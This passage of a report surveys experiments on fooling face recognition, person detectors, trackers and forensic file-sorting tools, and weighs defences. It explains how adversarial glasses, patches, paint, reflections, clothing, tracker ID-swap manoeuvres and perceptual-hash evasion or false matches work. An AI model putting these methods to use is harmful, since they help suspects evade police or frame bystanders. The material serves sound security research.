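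The most accurate algorithms are still highly vulnerable to morphs. In a 2026 presentation that Biometric Update covered in *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, NIST's Mei Ngan showed results for five leading developers. Over seven years, their algorithms had become much better at recognising the same person in different photographs, but their resistance to morphs had improved little if at all. One of the five is Idemia, whose software the National Physical Laboratory tested for British police. Ngan hopes that teaching algorithms to tell twins apart would also solve much of the morphing problem.

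Until then, organisations need separate software to detect morphs. Some detectors examine only the suspicious picture. They can be accurate on familiar kinds of morph, but CADE reports that their performance drops sharply on morphs made with an unfamiliar method. Others compare the picture with a second photograph of the person, such as one an officer takes on the spot. Ngan said one of the leading detectors of this kind would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 genuine photograph in 100.

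That false alarm rate is a problem if morphs are rare. If 10 of 10,000 passport applications contained morphs, the detector would catch about 7 of them and flag about 100 honest applicants. Ngan therefore suggests running such software in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. Police would be taking a risk if they treated a flag alone as evidence of fraud.

A gallery search can also expose a morph, because the picture may score highly against two different people. NIST tested this in 2022 with one genuine photograph of each person in the gallery. At the same rate of 1 false alarm in 100, the best method detected 92% of morphs when both people were in the gallery and 77% when only the applicant was. With a stricter limit of 1 in 1,000, the rates were 74% and 65%. These figures come from a different kind of test, so they don't mean that detection has got worse since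 2022.

This method helps police by identifying a possible accomplice as well as flagging the image. NIST has also begun to evaluate software designed to recover the two original faces from a morph. Such software could give investigators a second face to search for even when the accomplice isn't in the first gallery they used.

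## Experiments with worn, printed and projected attacks on face recognition

A burglar in front of a doorbell camera can't edit the video, so he has to attack the face recognition software with something he wears or holds, or with paint or projected light on his face. Wei and colleagues point out that any adversarial pattern must get through lens distortion, sensor noise, colour processing and compression before it reaches the software. The burglar also can't redesign the pattern if he turns his head or the light changes.

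### The first glasses

According to Wei and colleagues, the eyeglass frames that Mahmood Sharif and colleagues made in 2016 became the model for later physical attacks. In digital images, Sharif's team could fool the software by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 units. But printing and scanning a pattern shifted its pixels by an average of 22.9 units, which would have obscured such small changes. The team instead printed smooth patches of stronger colour on glossy paper and stuck them to the frames of real glasses.

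Three of the researchers wore the frames at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows. The software failed to recognise them in 80% to 100% of pictures, depending on the wearer and the model. Impersonation was less reliable. Of six attempts to pass as a randomly chosen person, four worked in at least 87% of pictures and two in only about 16%. One model could recognise only 10 people and the other 143, so an impersonator had far fewer lookalikes to outrank than in a police gallery.

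In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later trained a network to design the frames and reported that the new ones were more robust and less conspicuous.

### Averaging over simulated conditions

A worn pattern has to work in pictures nobody has taken yet, so the attacker's software simulates them. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) did this for a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. In each round, the software pasted the same sticker onto a photograph of the wearer many times, slightly varying the bend, tilt, position and cropping. It calculated how the sticker's colours should change to lower the similarity score in each picture, then adjusted the sticker according to the average.

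Let p be the printed pattern and g one simulated set of conditions, so that g(x, p) is the picture the camera would take. With f and s as before, an evader looks for the p that will

minimise the average, over many random g, of cos(f(g(x, p)), f(s)).

An impersonator maximises the same average with t in place of s. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. A detail that lowers the score at one angle but raises it at another has little effect on the average, so the finished pattern depends on features that help at most of the simulated angles. The pattern may still fail in conditions the simulation left out.

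Attackers often add two penalties to the calculation. One discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras record poorly, and the other discourages colours that a printer can't reproduce. Komkov and Petiushko dropped the colour penalty because it made no difference in their experiments.

The researchers tested their stickers on ten people aged 5 to 36, in a white-box attack on ArcFace, a widely used research model. Each person wore the same hat with and without the sticker. In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's ordinary photograph by more than 0.5. For nine of the ten people, the similarity fell to 0.2 or less, well below the loosest match threshold they quote for the model, about 0.33.

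The researchers also compared each picture with photographs of 1,000 strangers. At least one stranger almost always scored higher than the wearer, so the attack would probably have kept the wearer out of first place in a small gallery search. But each sticker suited only one person, who had to pose for photographs beforehand and wear the hat pulled down almost to the eyes.

### Recent tests on volunteers

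*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, from September 2025, describes a forehead patch that works for anyone who wears it, a grey rectangle with a symmetrical pattern. The researchers developed it using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned, without access to the model's internals.

Ten volunteers wore the patch while walking towards a camera for a minute, indoors and in daylight, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The software compared their faces with two public collections, to which the researchers had added ten pictures of each volunteer. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to design the patch, did so in 92% to 99%.

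These are rates per frame, and a police system may see the same person in many frames. If ArcFace gets a wearer wrong in 70% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets him wrong in all of ten frames is only about 3%. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the true chance is probably higher, but an investigator with a minute of video can still try several frames. This would help much less with FaceNet.

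In March 2026, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues reported a larger test of painted stripes and chevrons in *Adversarial Camouflage*. They looked for patterns that would work on any face and take five to ten minutes to paint. Twenty volunteers posed for 1,120 photographs in good light, at two distances and five head angles. Ten recognition models then classified pairs of photographs as showing the same person or different people.

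Average accuracy was 99.5% on unpainted faces and 80.2% with the most effective pattern. One version of FaceNet recognised painted volunteers 49% of the time, while the most resistant model recognised them 97% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model police use would therefore be unable to rely on the paint working.

The paint had looked far more effective in simulation. When the researchers used an image generator to add the same pattern to photographs, average accuracy fell to 26%. On real faces, the paint lowered the similarity scores, but often not enough to bring them below the match threshold. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, so they matched very strongly even without paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that the paint might work better in a search of a very large gallery, where more strangers have similar faces, but they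 didn't test this. Several volunteers found that their phones wouldn't unlock while they were painted.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, also from March, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed the pattern on a phone that the volunteer held near the mouth. Their software optimised each pattern for one person on three surrogate models at once, including ArcFace. They then tested the patterns on an unnamed commercial face recognition camera without knowing anything about the model it ran.

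Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times, making 125 trials for each version of the attack. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 56% of trials with a version that penalised sharp differences between pixels, and in 48% without the penalty. The difference is ten trials among five people, so it may be chance. The researchers had expected the penalty to matter less on a screen than on paper. Older attacks displayed on the same phone succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials. The researchers also tried Face++, a commercial online service, but report only similarity scores, which don't show how often it would have missed a match.

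### Projected light and reflections

An attacker can also change his appearance with light. Wei and colleagues describe systems that project a pattern onto the face, including one that models how skin reflects the light and how the camera processes it. Another system aims an invisible infrared laser at the camera's sensor. Projection attacks need dedicated equipment and controlled lighting, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues note, which makes them impractical for most burglars.

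Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a stage illusion from the 19th century. They put a sheet of glass at 45 degrees between the camera and the attacker's face, with a tablet lying flat beside it. The tablet displayed the face of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate, and the camera saw its reflection on top of the attacker's own face. If the glass reflects a share R of the light, then

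captured picture = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × reflected face.

The glass reflected about 9% of the light (R), so the reflection is faint when the face on the tablet and the attacker's face are equally bright. If the tablet is ten times brighter, the two contribute about equally, with 0.9 units of light from the reflection for every 0.91 from the attacker's face. The attacker therefore needs a bright screen and a dimly lit face.

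The researchers displayed the attackers' faces on a laptop within 36 inches (about 90 cm) of the camera instead of testing live people. They argued that using real people would not have changed their conclusions. That seems optimistic, because a person moves and the reflection has to stay lined up with their face.

Even with a motionless face, impersonation rarely worked. The researchers tested five models at a threshold where 1 in 100 comparisons between different people would match by chance. The face matched the chosen victim in 0% to 7.3% of frames, depending on the model. At a looser threshold of 1 in 20, it matched in 0.5% to 9.3%. NIST's morph tests use a stricter threshold of about 1 in 10,000.

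The researchers report that ArcFace accepted about 33% of the attack frames at the looser threshold. In 25% of all frames, it matched the picture to someone who was neither the attacker nor the intended victim. Some of those matches would probably have happened by chance at such a loose threshold. They still matter to an investigation, because a failed attempt to incriminate one person could lead police to another.

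Worn attacks have also worked better for evasion than for impersonation. A general-purpose pattern like the forehead patch can be enough for evasion. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe an earlier makeup attack for impersonation that required photographs of the attacker and the target, and a new calculation for each attacker. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) notes that high-quality makeup can succeed at impersonation, so skill in applying it may matter as much as optimisation.

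### Door cameras and street cameras

A camera that controls a door usually sees a person who stands close, faces it and wants to be recognised. Hiding from such a camera mostly keeps the person outside. The phone-screen experiment stopped the camera from recognising authorised users, which would help someone on a police watchlist but not an employee trying to get into the office. An intruder would need to impersonate an authorised user, which is harder.

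These incentives are reversed on the street, where a wanted man gains from evasion. But the camera may be far away, above him and pointing at a crowd. Distance helps him by removing detail from his face, but it also removes detail from the adversarial pattern. Even at close range the software uses little detail. The hat sticker was 400 by 900 pixels, but ArcFace received the whole face at 112 by 112. If a street camera records a face 30 pixels wide, a forehead patch might be only a few pixels high.

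The recent experiments leave this largely untested. The reflection worked at less than a metre, and the paint study used high-quality portraits. People wearing the forehead patch walked towards the camera, which is closer to street surveillance, but the researchers describe the test as a proof of concept under controlled conditions. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* cites a more relevant earlier study, in which a fabric face mask with an adversarial pattern reduced re-identification on CCTV to about 3%.

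Infrared cameras add another uncertainty because a pattern designed for visible light may look different to them. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif note that access-control systems often use near-infrared face recognition, which people have assumed is more secure. They developed separate physical attacks to test that assumption.

### Detecting masks, screens and other fakes

Companies that sell face recognition for phones and doors can defend against some of these attacks with presentation attack detection, which is software that checks whether the face in front of the camera is real and unaltered. It may look for the texture of paper, the fine patterns a screen produces, or signs of life such as blinking. Some systems ask the person to move. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists 3D masks, projected patches and adversarial glasses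 among the objects used in presentation attacks.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka set three such detectors to flag 1 genuine face in 100 as an attack, then showed them strong versions of the reflection attack. The detectors accepted 80% to 96% of the attack frames as genuine.

The comparison frames weaken that conclusion. They were photographs of a laptop screen with no reflection, and the detectors accepted 90% to 95% of them. The researchers treated them as live faces because the laptop stood in for a person. But such software should reject a face on a screen, so the detectors were failing before the attack began. Adding the reflection made two of the three detectors accept fewer frames.

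Experiments with solid objects provide better evidence that an attack can get past these checks. Wei and colleagues say that one team 3D-printed a textured covering shaped to fit the face because anti-spoofing software detects flat accessories more easily. The covering reportedly got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems, but it required specialised printing and a precise fit.

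A shirt with a face printed on it is much simpler to make. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* cites earlier work that found leading face recognition systems highly vulnerable to such shirts.

The forehead, paint and phone studies don't report tests of a separate presentation attack detector. Leonenkova and colleagues say they did not test proprietary defences. A detector might not catch face paint, because the camera is still recording a living person's face. A detector strict enough to flag the paint might also flag ordinary makeup.

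This defence would be harder to use on a street camera than at a door, because police can't ask everyone who walks past to blink or turn their head. As with morph detection, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 would probably flag far more ordinary passers-by than people wearing an adversarial pattern. Police could still use the defence after a crime to check a handful of probe images, with an analyst looking at each flagged picture.

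### Would an ordinary mask or hat have worked?

An adversarial pattern's effect should be measured by how much better it hides someone than a plain object of the same size. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* made this comparison with image files, pasting three different rectangles onto the same part of the forehead. The table shows how often each model then failed to match two pictures of the same person.

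| Rectangle on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Adversarial pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The pattern matters on ArcFace, where a plain rectangle has almost no effect. FaceNet is easier to confuse, and an unoptimised picture of somebody else's forehead defeats it in more than two-thirds of comparisons. The patch's strong results when transferred to FaceNet may therefore be due as much to that model's weakness as to the patch.

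The other experiments also suggest that a small covering without an adversarial pattern does little to prevent recognition. Wearers were much more recognisable in the hat alone than in the hat with a sticker. Volunteers painted with a random pattern were recognised 94.9% of the time on average, compared with 80.2% for the best adversarial pattern. Leonenkova and colleagues say that a phone with a black, white or randomly patterned screen did not hide the person holding it, but they give no recognition rates for these controls.

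A burglar could cover much more of his face with a balaclava, or with a plain mask, sunglasses and a cap, but the forehead, paint and phone studies did not test these disguises. Borsukiewicz and colleagues accept that covering the face would usually be simpler and provide stronger anonymity. They see their paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, not as a complete disguise. People can also easily notice the paint and the forehead patch, so these methods offer little secrecy to make up for being less reliable.

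When a suspect wears a balaclava, the detective knows there is no usable face, but a patch may leave a face that looks good enough to search. The search may then return a list of innocent people.

Because the patch is visible in the probe image, an analyst can choose a frame in which it is hidden or badly angled, or cover it with a plain grey rectangle and search again. The first row of the table suggests that covering it would usually restore the match on ArcFace, where plain grey caused only 2.3% of comparisons to fail. This would be much less reliable on SphereFace, where 29.4% failed. The analyst should keep the original image and record the edit.

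## Experiments on detecting and following people in video

Video software can record that a person in a red jacket was near a station even when a balaclava prevents a face search from working. To stay out of those records, the wearer has to evade the person detector, the software that finds people in each frame.

### How a patch keeps someone out of the records

A detector proposes many overlapping boxes in a frame. It gives each box a label, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then drops boxes that score below a threshold, typically about 0.5, and removes duplicates. Only the remaining boxes reach the tracker and the searchable records.

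The attacker designs a patch that lowers the scores of the "person" boxes, averaging over many simulated conditions as with the worn face patterns.

Suppose a detector gives a man crossing the road a confidence score of 0.9 without an adversarial patch and 0.4 with one. If 0.4 is below the detector's threshold, it discards his box, and a search for people on that road at that time won't find him, although the video still shows him. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* that tools that search or summarise video also miss the people the detector misses.

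In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues showed that a pattern printed on paper could stop detection software from detecting the person holding it. Other researchers then put patterns on T-shirts and simulated how cloth creases. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* that one such T-shirt worked only from the front.

Yan and colleagues' newer patch also disrupts how detectors position boxes and remove duplicates. They pasted it onto photographs and tested eight detectors, mostly from the YOLO family, which is common in real-time video analysis. They scored each detector by average precision, counting its results on the unaltered photographs as 100%. When they prepared the patch on the detector being tested, average precision on one collection of photographs fell to between 0.9% and 28%. It stayed below 45% for every combination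 of detectors they tried.

The 2019 method did nearly as well as the new patch on some detectors. It cut YOLOv3's precision to 13.9%, compared with 12.0% for the new patch. But Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, found that the 2019 method hid only about 35% of people from YOLOv3 in photographs from the same collection. The two teams used different measures and test set-ups, so neither team's figure reliably shows how often the 2019 method would work on a street.

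Yan and colleagues also printed their patch as a 24-centimetre square and tested it on volunteers, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. They report high success rates, but the camera was never more than 1.5 metres away. They describe that distance as far range for surveillance, though few street cameras are that close to pedestrians.

### Hiding for a whole clip

One second of video often contains 30 frames, and a single detection may be enough to create a record. Suppose a patch hides its wearer in 80% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the wearer in all 30 is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. If the failures coincide completely, the patch hides the wearer in either every frame or none, and the chance is 80%.

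Real video falls between these extremes because neighbouring frames look alike. If the 30 frames contain only five distinct views, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The per-frame attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the wearer would get past a camera unrecorded.

In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured both rates. They made a patterned shirt, trousers and hat, and optimised the patterns over whole simulated walks, giving the most weight to the frames where the detector was most confident. They then recorded 200 clips of people wearing real clothes and ran YOLOv3 on the clips.

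| Version of the outfit | Frames hidden, on average | Clips hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Optimised frame by frame | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| No simulation of moving cloth | 56.6% | 2.1% |

The outfit hid its wearer in 86.2% of frames and throughout 39.6% of clips. If frames were independent, it would hide the wearer for 30 in a row only about 1% of the time, so the hidden frames clearly cluster. The clustering may be even stronger, because the test for clips was stricter. A frame counted as hidden if either the confidence score or the box's overlap with the person was low, while a clip counted only if both stayed low throughout.

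Optimising over whole walks raised the share of hidden frames by about a fifth, but it raised the share of hidden clips more than ninefold. A benchmark of single pictures would not have shown most of that difference.

Even with the outfit that best evaded detection, many clips contained useful evidence. In the 10% of frames where the wearer was easiest to detect, the detector's average confidence was about 0.52, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.3. A live alert might come too late, but an investigator who searches the recording afterwards may need only one of those frames.

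Someone the software is already following is harder to hide, because a tracker can remember a person's path for a while after the detector loses him and resume it when he reappears. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, cite earlier work in which an attack had to defeat the detector at least 98% of the time over 60 frames to affect tracking, which allows one failure in about two seconds. They say no attack on a detector had managed this. Zhou and colleagues' outfit may come close in its best clips.

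In their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) list other conditions that single-frame tests leave out, including changes of distance and camera, the use of thermal cameras, and whether anyone could plausibly wear the pattern in public. They say most studies cover only the easier conditions.

Camera height can affect how well an adversarial outfit works. Zhou and colleagues used simulated video to test an earlier outfit whose designers had reported good results near eye level. When the camera looked down at 40 degrees, the earlier outfit hid the wearer in only 21% of frames, compared with 87% for the new outfit. Many street cameras look down on people, so an eye-level test can overstate the threat.

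### Giving one person's path to another

A tracker gives each person a number that should stay with that person from frame to frame. It predicts where each person will be next, usually by assuming steady movement, and compares these predictions with the boxes the detector just drew. It then pairs predictions with boxes so that the total distance between them is as small as possible.

Suppose an offender's path is A and a bystander's is B. Let a and b be their actual positions in the new frame, and d the distance between a position and a prediction. The tracker swaps the two people when

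d(a, B) + d(b, A) < d(a, A) + d(b, B).

In a simplified example, the offender hurries up behind the bystander and then slows abruptly. The tracker predicts that the offender will be 10.3 metres along the pavement and the bystander 10.0 metres, but the offender is at 9.8 metres and the bystander at 10.1. The correct pairing has a total error of 0.6 metres and the wrong pairing 0.4, so the tracker chooses the wrong one. Real trackers usually measure how much boxes overlap instead of distances along a pavement, but they have the same weakness.

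Wang and colleagues tested this attack, which needs no patch and does not alter the video. In simulation, software calculated the attacker's path as he moved. SORT, a simple tracker whose workings were fully available to the software, swapped the identities in all 100 runs. The same method caused five other trackers to swap them in 74% to 93% of runs, without using information about how those trackers worked. None of the six swapped identities in simulated crossings without an attack.

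The simulation favoured the attacker, because the two pedestrians looked identical and the detector's bounding boxes were perfect. The team therefore also filmed real people from a rooftop. In the footage, the attacker made simple changes of speed without computer guidance. The table shows how often each tracker gave one person's ID number to the other.

| Tracker | Similar clothes, no attack | Similar clothes, attack | Different clothes, no attack | Different clothes, attack |
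|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 8% | 30% | 6% | 32.5% |
| ByteTrack | 12% | 40% | 8% | 30% |
| OC-SORT | 6% | 27.5% | 6% | 32.5% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 14% | 45% | 10% | 22.5% |
| BoT-SORT | 4% | 6.5% | 2% | 5% |
| StrongSORT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

StrongSORT's resistance to a person improvising is encouraging, but it made the error in 84% of the simulated attacks and might not resist someone who moved more precisely. Wang and colleagues suggest that augmented-reality glasses might one day guide an attacker in real time.

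A swap could put the wrong person at a crime scene. For example, a camera might record a man breaking a shop window, and the tracker labels him number 7. When he passes a commuter at the corner, the number moves to the commuter, so the stored path runs from the shop window to the commuter's front door. An officer then runs a face search on a clear image from the end of the path, and it correctly identifies the commuter. A second face recognition algorithm would return the same name. The officer would find the mistake only by watching the moment when the two men passed.

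This can also happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSORT, a popular older tracker, mixed people up in 22.5% to 30% of ordinary crossings when their clothes differed and in 35% to 40% when their clothes were similar. Police therefore have reason to check these crossings even if nobody is trying to deceive them.

Other attacks make the tracker follow a false path. Wang and colleagues describe one in which a patch shifts the detected box away from the direction a person is moving. The tracker follows the false movement, loses the person and later gives him a new number. Another attack erases a person's real box and draws several false ones around it, each of which may start a new path. These attacks have mostly involved editing stored video, so they are more relevant to footage a third party hands over than to a suspect in the street. Dela Cruz and colleagues report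 that a 2024 attack called PapMOT used a printable patch instead.

### Recognising clothes on another camera

Claudel and colleagues pasted patches into pictures of pedestrians to disrupt the comparison of clothing and build that links a person's paths on different cameras. The detector still records the person on both cameras, but a search that starts from one record may not find the other. The patches worked just as well on a second public collection of pedestrian pictures, where they reduced the search's precision to 0.3%.

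The experiment compared the adversarial patch with a random one but not with a change of clothes, such as taking off a jacket, so it doesn't show that a suspect would gain much by using the patch instead of this simpler method.

Dressing like another person could help someone shift suspicion. In Wang and colleagues' rooftop test, similar clothes doubled the attack's success rate from 22.5% to 45% against Deep OC-SORT, which compares appearance as well as movement. Clothing made little difference against SORT and OC-SORT, which don't use appearance. A match on a common black coat should therefore carry little weight unless the face, the timing or other evidence supports it.

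### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat, so ordinary printed colours have little effect on it. Zhu and colleagues attached squares of insulating material to the inside of clothes. The squares appear dark in thermal images, but the clothes look normal to people. They used 3D models of a body and clothing to decide where to put the squares so that the pattern would work from all sides.

The clothes defeated the YOLOv9 detector in about 80% of tests indoors and 77% outdoors. Randomly placed squares of insulation succeeded in about 27% of tests indoors and 23% outdoors. The insulation therefore had some effect by itself, but most of the success came from the arrangement.

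Long and colleagues designed a shirt to defeat both visible-light and thermal cameras. If it works, police could not count on a visible-light camera to catch someone who hides from a thermal one. The shirt looks plain black until a battery heats it, which reveals a coloured pattern within 50 seconds and creates a heat pattern.

When the researchers pasted the patterns into existing pictures, the coloured one hid 38% to 54% of people from visible-light detectors, depending on the model. The heat pattern hid 80% to 89% of people in a collection of infrared pictures. These rates come from different pictures, so they don't show how often both cameras would miss the same person at the same moment.

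On YOLOv3 the rates were 54.4% for visible light and 85.4% for infrared. If the same rates applied to paired pictures, both cameras would miss the person at least 39.8% of the time, because the two rates add up to 39.8 percentage points more than 100%. They would both miss him at most 54.4% of the time, when every visible-light miss was also an infrared miss. At least one camera would therefore detect him in roughly 46% to 60% of pictures.

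According to the paper's abstract, the success rate was above 80% in real surveillance settings, but the main text supports this with example scenes and no table of trials. The coloured pattern became less effective beyond 30 metres, where it looked small and blurred, while the heat pattern still worked. The shirt worked only within about 35 degrees of the camera's line of sight.

### Defences

There is much less experimental evidence on defences than on attacks. Dela Cruz and colleagues call the defences fragmented and say that one designed for a particular pattern or sensor often fails with another camera or at another distance. Both Yan and colleagues and Long and colleagues tested their patches on ordinary detectors with no added defence, so their results don't show how well a protected system would perform.

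In adversarial training, developers would add pictures of people wearing patches to the detector's training data, with the people correctly labelled. As with face recognition, this would probably help most against patches similar to those in the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could make a comparable change to trackers by adjusting them to allow for sudden changes of speed. They have not tested this, and they warn that it might cause more errors when people walk normally.

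A patch detector would look for the pattern itself and cover it or alert an operator. Claudel and colleagues found that their patch drew nearly all of the recognition model's response, so software might be able to find a patch by looking for that imbalance. An attacker who knew about this check could look for a pattern that produced a weaker response, though this might make the attack less effective. A detector that looks for printed patterns would also miss Zhu and colleagues' hidden insulation and any attack that uses only movement.

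Software can also check whether a path is physically plausible. It could flag for review a person who vanishes in the middle of an empty square, or a path along which the person's white shirt becomes a black coat. Wang and colleagues say that such checks might catch the attack that surrounds someone with false boxes. But people often disappear behind buses, so the check would raise many false alarms. It would also miss anyone whose clothes hid him from the moment he entered the picture. Zhou and colleagues in effect attacked this defence by optimising their outfit to leave no frame in which the detector was confident.

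Long and colleagues' shirt is designed for a system that compares images from two kinds of camera. If only one camera detects a person, the software could treat the mismatch as a warning. The calculation above suggests that this would often expose the wearer, but that calculation relies on edited pictures. At night, when a thermal camera detects people whom an ordinary camera can't see, mismatches would be common even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

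Wang and colleagues also suggest using several cameras or a laser scanner to measure depth, which would help a tracker separate people who overlap in a flat picture. This might be practical at an airport, but it would cost much more across a city. Police also can't add depth measurements to a doorbell video they receive after a crime.

Investigators have simpler options with recorded footage. They can run a second detector, which the attacker may not have prepared for. Zhou and colleagues' real outfit hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 86.2% of frames, but from Deformable DETR, a detector with a different design, in only 62.8%. Both tests used the same clips, so running both detectors would have found the wearer in at least 37% of frames on average. Investigators can also lower the confidence threshold for the few minutes around a crime and check the extra boxes by eye. If the case depends on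 who walked through a particular door, an officer can watch that part of the video without the software.

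## Experiments on tools that sort, match and authenticate digital files

An examiner with a seized phone depends on software much more than an officer who can rewatch a few minutes of video. The software sorts the pictures, matches them to known illegal material and sometimes estimates whether a recording is fake. An attacker can also alter these files directly, without needing a pattern that still works after a camera records it.

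A suspect usually wants the software to miss a file, while someone else might want it to flag an innocent file on another person's phone. Both can be attempted without attacking the extraction software itself, which flaws in Cellebrite's products made possible, or planting instructions for a language model that reads the files.

### An attack on a weapons classifier

In *Enabling Trust in Deep Learning Models* (2018), Kuppa, Grzonkowski and Lekhac attacked Image Analyzer, a commercial service that flagged pictures for forensics and security companies. A customer uploaded a picture and got back a probability score for each of five categories: terrorism, weapons, pornography, gore and drugs. At the recommended threshold of 50%, the service would wrongly flag about 1% to 2% of pictures.

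The researchers couldn't see inside the model, so they used seven surrogate models to prepare the altered pictures. They first tried four published attacks on 400 pictures of assault rifles. Depending on the attack and the surrogate, only 2% to 17% of the pictures scored below the threshold. Some attacks made the service return an error instead of a score, which an administrator might have noticed.

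The researchers' own method worked much better. It concentrated changes on the parts of each picture that influenced the results of several surrogates at once, and between 84% and 97% of the pictures scored below the threshold. The method used 856 queries to the service, while two older query-based attacks used at least 7,600 and got only 18% and 55% of pictures past it. Image Analyzer allowed 10,000 queries on a test account.

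The failed attacks serve as a control. One of them altered every picture but got only 2% of them past the service, so the classifier normally recognised these rifles, and the high success rates of other attacks were not due to a poor classifier. But the experiment probably favoured the attackers, because the pictures came from ImageNet, a public collection that researchers commonly use to train models like the surrogates. The surrogates may therefore have been trained on the same pictures that were attacked, which would not be true of a suspect's own photographs.

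The changes could also be fairly large, up to 32 steps on a 256-step colour scale. A person might notice them in a picture on a screen, but that would matter less on a seized phone, because the attack is meant to put the picture so far down the list that nobody opens it.

The researchers did not test the other categories, partly because of their sensitive content, so the result doesn't show how easily someone could hide pictures of drugs or abuse. The service has also changed since the study. Kuppa and colleagues noted that the company often retrained its models, which could have undone an attack a suspect had prepared months before his arrest.

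### Missed pictures without an optimised attack

At the University of Cagliari, Sanna, Regano and colleagues tested two newer products for *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (2024). Magnet AI, part of Magnet Axiom, labels pictures and chats. Excire Photo AI, used by the X-Ways Forensics software, recognises objects and faces. The abstract mentions about 200 pictures and another 100 sent in three chats, but the main text describes 200 pictures for nudity tests, another 200 for face tests, and three chats of more than 100 messages each.

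The researchers mostly used unusual or synthetic pictures and did not optimise any of them to fool the software. Their study therefore shows how the products handle unfamiliar material, but gives no attack success rate comparable with the one for Image Analyzer.

Magnet AI recognised many real nude pictures but missed others that did not obviously differ from them in content, lighting or contrast. It also flagged clothes with naked bodies printed on them, and labelled a picture of grapes as drugs. An examiner can dismiss false positives like these in a few seconds, but a missed picture is more serious because the examiner may never learn that it exists.

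The chat tests found larger gaps. Magnet AI did not flag a single message, explicit or coded. Its chat analysis covers only grooming and sexual conversation, so the chats about drugs and weapons were not a fair test, but it also missed all 50 messages about sex in another chat. The only labels it gave to pictures sent in the chats were nudity and drugs, although it also had a weapons category and the weapons chat contained 25 pictures from public weapon collections.

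Excire had trouble recognizing faces. In one example with 20 pictures, a search for the actor Brad Pitt found three genuine pictures of him and two deepfakes, but missed three other deepfakes. Searches by name or face often returned people with no evident resemblance, and on average the false matches outnumbered the correct ones. The software also usually failed to link pictures of the same person before and after gender-affirming surgery. An examiner who relied on such a search to find everyone a suspect had photographed could miss a victim and wrongly identify a stranger.

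Sanna and colleagues note that anyone can get Excire as a standalone product with a trial licence. A suspect could therefore run his pictures through it, keep those it mislabels and alter the rest, without knowing anything about surrogate models. He would still have to guess which product the police use.

### How perceptual hashes match known pictures

A perceptual hash, unlike a classifier, finds only pictures close to ones already on a list. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bugs in our Pockets* that organisations fighting child sexual abuse compile such lists and share the hashes, so that companies can look for the pictures without possessing them.

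Let h(x) be the hash of picture x, usually a string of ones and zeros. The distance d between two hashes is normally the number of positions where they differ. With a threshold T, the software reports a match between x and a listed picture y when

d(h(x), h(y)) ≤ T.

Meta's PDQ method produces 256-bit hashes. If T is 70, a resized copy of a listed picture, whose hash might differ from the original's in ten positions, is a clear match. The hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 positions if each bit were a coin toss.

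To evade the match, a suspect needs a small change δ that moves the copy's hash away from the original's:

d(h(x + δ), h(x)) > T.

In the example, he has to change at least 71 bits, and it doesn't matter which. To force a false match, an attacker starts with an innocent picture x and has to bring its hash close to that of an illegal picture y:

d(h(x + δ), h(y)) ≤ T.

To force a false match, an attacker must correct about 58 of the 128 differing bits without changing the ones that already agree. A lower threshold makes this harder. If the software allowed only 25 differences, the attacker would have to correct about 103 bits. But a lower threshold also makes evasion easier, so no single threshold protects well against both attacks.

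### Why studies of evasion disagree

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested PDQ, two versions of pHash, and two simpler methods, aHash and dHash. They built lists of 100,000 ordinary pictures and attacked a total of 10,000 of them for each method. All but one of the attacks avoided a match, a success rate of more than 99.9%. They did not test PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash, or NeuralHash, which Apple designed to scan pictures on its customers' devices.

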